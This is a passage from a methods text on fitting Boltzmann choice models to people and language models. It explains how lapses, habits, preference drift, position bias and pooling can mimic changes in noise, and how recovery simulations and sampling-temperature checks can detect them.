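| 5% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

With the ordinary likelihood, three coin flips in 60 choices halved the correlation for β but left the one for the discount rate intact. Estimating a lapse rate as well did not solve the problem. The correlation for β was then only 0.42 even without coin flips, probably because β and the lapse rate can compensate for each other.

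The bounded method has a bias that the correlations do not show. With two options and plenty of data, minimising the bounded penalty multiplies the fitted log-odds of a true Boltzmann agent by 1/t. With t = 0.8, a β of 2 becomes 2.5, while g stays correct. The factor cancels if the analyst uses the same t in both periods. But if the design has only two stakes, the method multiplies the log-odds by 1/t whether or not the agent lapses, so it cannot correct for lapses. To do that, it needs a mixture of easy and hard choices.

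A more direct check is to add some very easy choices. If the experimenter pays the agent in the running example a bonus of three units for choosing A, its log-odds of choosing A are 8 and it should err about once in 3,000 choices. With a 10% lapse rate, it errs in 5% of these choices. In 60 such choices, the chance of at least one error is 95% if the agent lapses at this rate and 2% if it doesn't lapse.

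### Habits

Perseveration can raise or lower the estimate of β. In an online experiment in Japan, 453 people chose repeatedly between two images that brought wins and losses. A learning model with a repetition term described their choices best. Without that term, the estimated learning rates were lower and the estimated β was higher.

Simulations confirmed that leaving out the repetition term caused the bias. With a true β of 4 and a repetition strength above 2, which is close to the median for these people, the model without the term estimated β at more than twice its true value. A low learning rate keeps the estimated values stable, which imitates repetition, but it also shrinks the differences between them. The fit then raises β to compensate. A patient group with weaker habits would therefore look noisier than healthy people, even if both groups followed rewards equally closely.

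In the added-stake design, the direction of the error depends on the order of the trials. Suppose β is 2, the stakes give log-odds of ±1.54, and the agent's habit of repeating its previous choice adds 1 to the log-odds of that choice. If the experimenter mixes the two stakes at random, habit often favors the worse option, and the estimate of β is about 1.6. If the experimenter presents each stake in a long block, habit mostly favors the better option, and the estimate is about 2.8. Using random order in one period and blocks in the other would make a steady agent appear to change its temperature by a factor of 1.7.

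The analyst can test for habit by adding the previous choice to the fitted model. With language models, the experimenter can also start a new conversation for each choice, as Foster did in the main experiments. When he instead showed six language models their earlier choices and asked for an even mix of two letters, five of them switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. A fitted model that ignores this switching will be wrong in the opposite direction from one that ignores perseveration.

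The effect of practice is harder to remove. When people in the Japanese experiment repeated the task about six weeks later, both their β and their repetition strength had risen. A before-and-after study of people therefore needs a comparison group that takes both tests without being exposed to the suspected cause of change.

### Mixtures that look like noise

Suppose an agent's β stays at 2, but g is 2 in the first half of a session and 0 in the second, perhaps because the agent has eaten enough of A. At a fee of 0.23, it picks A 97% of the time in the first half and 39% in the second, or 68% overall. At a fee of 1.77, it picks A 32% of the time overall. A fit to the whole session gives g = 1 and β = 0.98. If g was steady at 1 in the earlier period, the analyst will report that the temperature doubled, although the agent followed its current preference equally closely in both periods.

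Fitting the two halves separately reveals the drift. If the agent switches between states at unknown times, the analyst can compare neighbouring answers to the same question. At a fee of 0.23, two independent choices would agree 56% of the time, but two choices from the same state agree 74% of the time on average. This comparison works only if each state lasts for several trials. If the preference fluctuates independently on every trial, the choices can be exactly those of a Boltzmann agent with a steady preference, as in the logistic example from the discussion of error models.

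Different prompts can act like different states. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 reasoned before answering and chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action was chosen exactly 50% of the time overall. An analyst with only the pooled data would think the agent was indifferent or completely random, even though the listing order predicted every choice.

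Balancing the order of the options therefore removes a position bias from the average but adds apparent noise. If the first position is worth 2 units of log-odds, the arithmetic is the same as for the agent whose g moved between 2 and 0, and a true β of 2 again appears as 0.98. The analyst should include position and label in the model instead of just averaging over them. Foster sampled each of 12 versions of each prompt repeatedly, so it was possible to test whether the versions shared a single choice probability. In 35 of 36 comparisons, they did not.

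Pooling people creates the same problem. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experiments estimate a single Boltzmann parameter for a whole group, although its members probably differ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber got a better fit when their model let players differ, which supports this concern.

### Cross-model recovery

Cross-model recovery measures how often such failures would lead to a wrong verdict in a particular design:

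1. Write a richer model that includes one suspected departure, such as lapses, habit or drift.
2. Simulate two periods in which β and g stay the same but the departure appears or grows.
3. Fit the simple model and apply the same tests as in the real analysis.
4. Count how often the verdict is a change in temperature or reward. Every such verdict is false.

The table gives approximate results for an agent with β = 2 and g = 1, calculated from the large-sample formulas. The choices are split evenly between two fees, 0.23 and 1.77, except in the last row, where the fees are further apart in the second period. The last two columns show how often a 5% test would report a change in β, with 200 or 2,000 choices per period.

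| What appears in the second period | Estimated β | Estimated g | False reports, 200 choices | False reports, 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lapses | 1.73 | 1 | 13% | 74% |
| Repetition worth 1 unit of log-odds, random order | 1.64 | 1 | 20% | 94% |
| g is 2 for half the session, then 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 90% | over 99% |
| Wider fees, with full range adaptation | 1 | 1 | 98% | over 99% |

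Collecting more choices makes the false reports more common, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. With only two stakes, a good fit does not show that the agent follows the model.

If the false-report rate is too high, the experimenter can add the departure to the fitted model or change the design so that the departure no longer resembles a change in β. The new version needs an ordinary recovery check, because each extra parameter makes the others harder to estimate.

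*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to four versions of GPT. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the estimated inverse temperature rose and loss aversion fell, so both noise and preferences appear to have changed. But even the best model explained only about half of the variation in choices (average R² of 0.51).

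Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that such trends could also arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and pick the highest. This one change in procedure could both raise β and lower loss aversion. Researchers could test this by simulating agents that calculate expected values on a growing share of trials, fitting the risky-choice model to their choices, and checking whether estimated β rises and estimated loss aversion falls.

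### Imposing a known change

Simulations test only the departures from the model that the experimenter thinks of. Another check is to change the real agent in a known way. For example, the experimenter could raise the payment for A by half a unit, leave the increase out of m, and see whether the estimate of g rises by 0.5 while the estimate of β stays the same. It is harder to add a known amount of noise to people's choices, because nobody knows in advance how much less consistent something like time pressure will make them.

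Language models make this easier, because doubling the sampling temperature τ exactly halves the log-odds of a single-token answer if the sampler doesn't discard unlikely tokens. This rule applies to each prompt separately, not to pooled prompts. In the position-bias example, doubling τ lowers the pooled estimate of β only from 0.98 to 0.80. A fall of much less than half is therefore a sign that the data mix several prompts or states.

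Foster's experiment meets most of these conditions. He ran three models on his own hardware, turned off the settings that discard unlikely tokens, and varied τ from 0.25 to as much as 2 for single-letter answers. Higher values pushed the choices for each prompt towards an even split, as the rule predicts. He did not fit β and g, so the experiment does not show whether an analysis would have identified the right cause.

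It also shows how the check can fail. When Foster asked Gemma 4 to choose between two letters with stated unequal probabilities, it gave the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers, across every value of τ he kept. The model's raw scores for the two letters were so far apart that changing τ had no visible effect. To avoid this, the experimenter needs stakes at which the model sometimes picks each option. Raising τ further is not always possible, because the model may start giving invalid answers. Foster dropped any setting at which more than 5% of replies in a first test were invalid.

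*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also reports that varying τ from 0 to 1 had no significant effect on the consistency score, either for risky choices or for choices about sharing with others. The score may be too coarse to detect the extra noise, or the noise may not have affected the final choices. Either way, a researcher could not use an unchanged score as evidence that τ stayed the same.

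Sampling temperature τ divides every part of the log-odds, including any bias b, so changing τ does not move the indifference point. If retraining lowered β but left b alone, the indifference point would move, and an experimenter who ignored b would mistake this for a change in reward. Even a perfect result with τ does not test for this error, but the experimenter can do so by simulating agents with a fixed b and a falling β.
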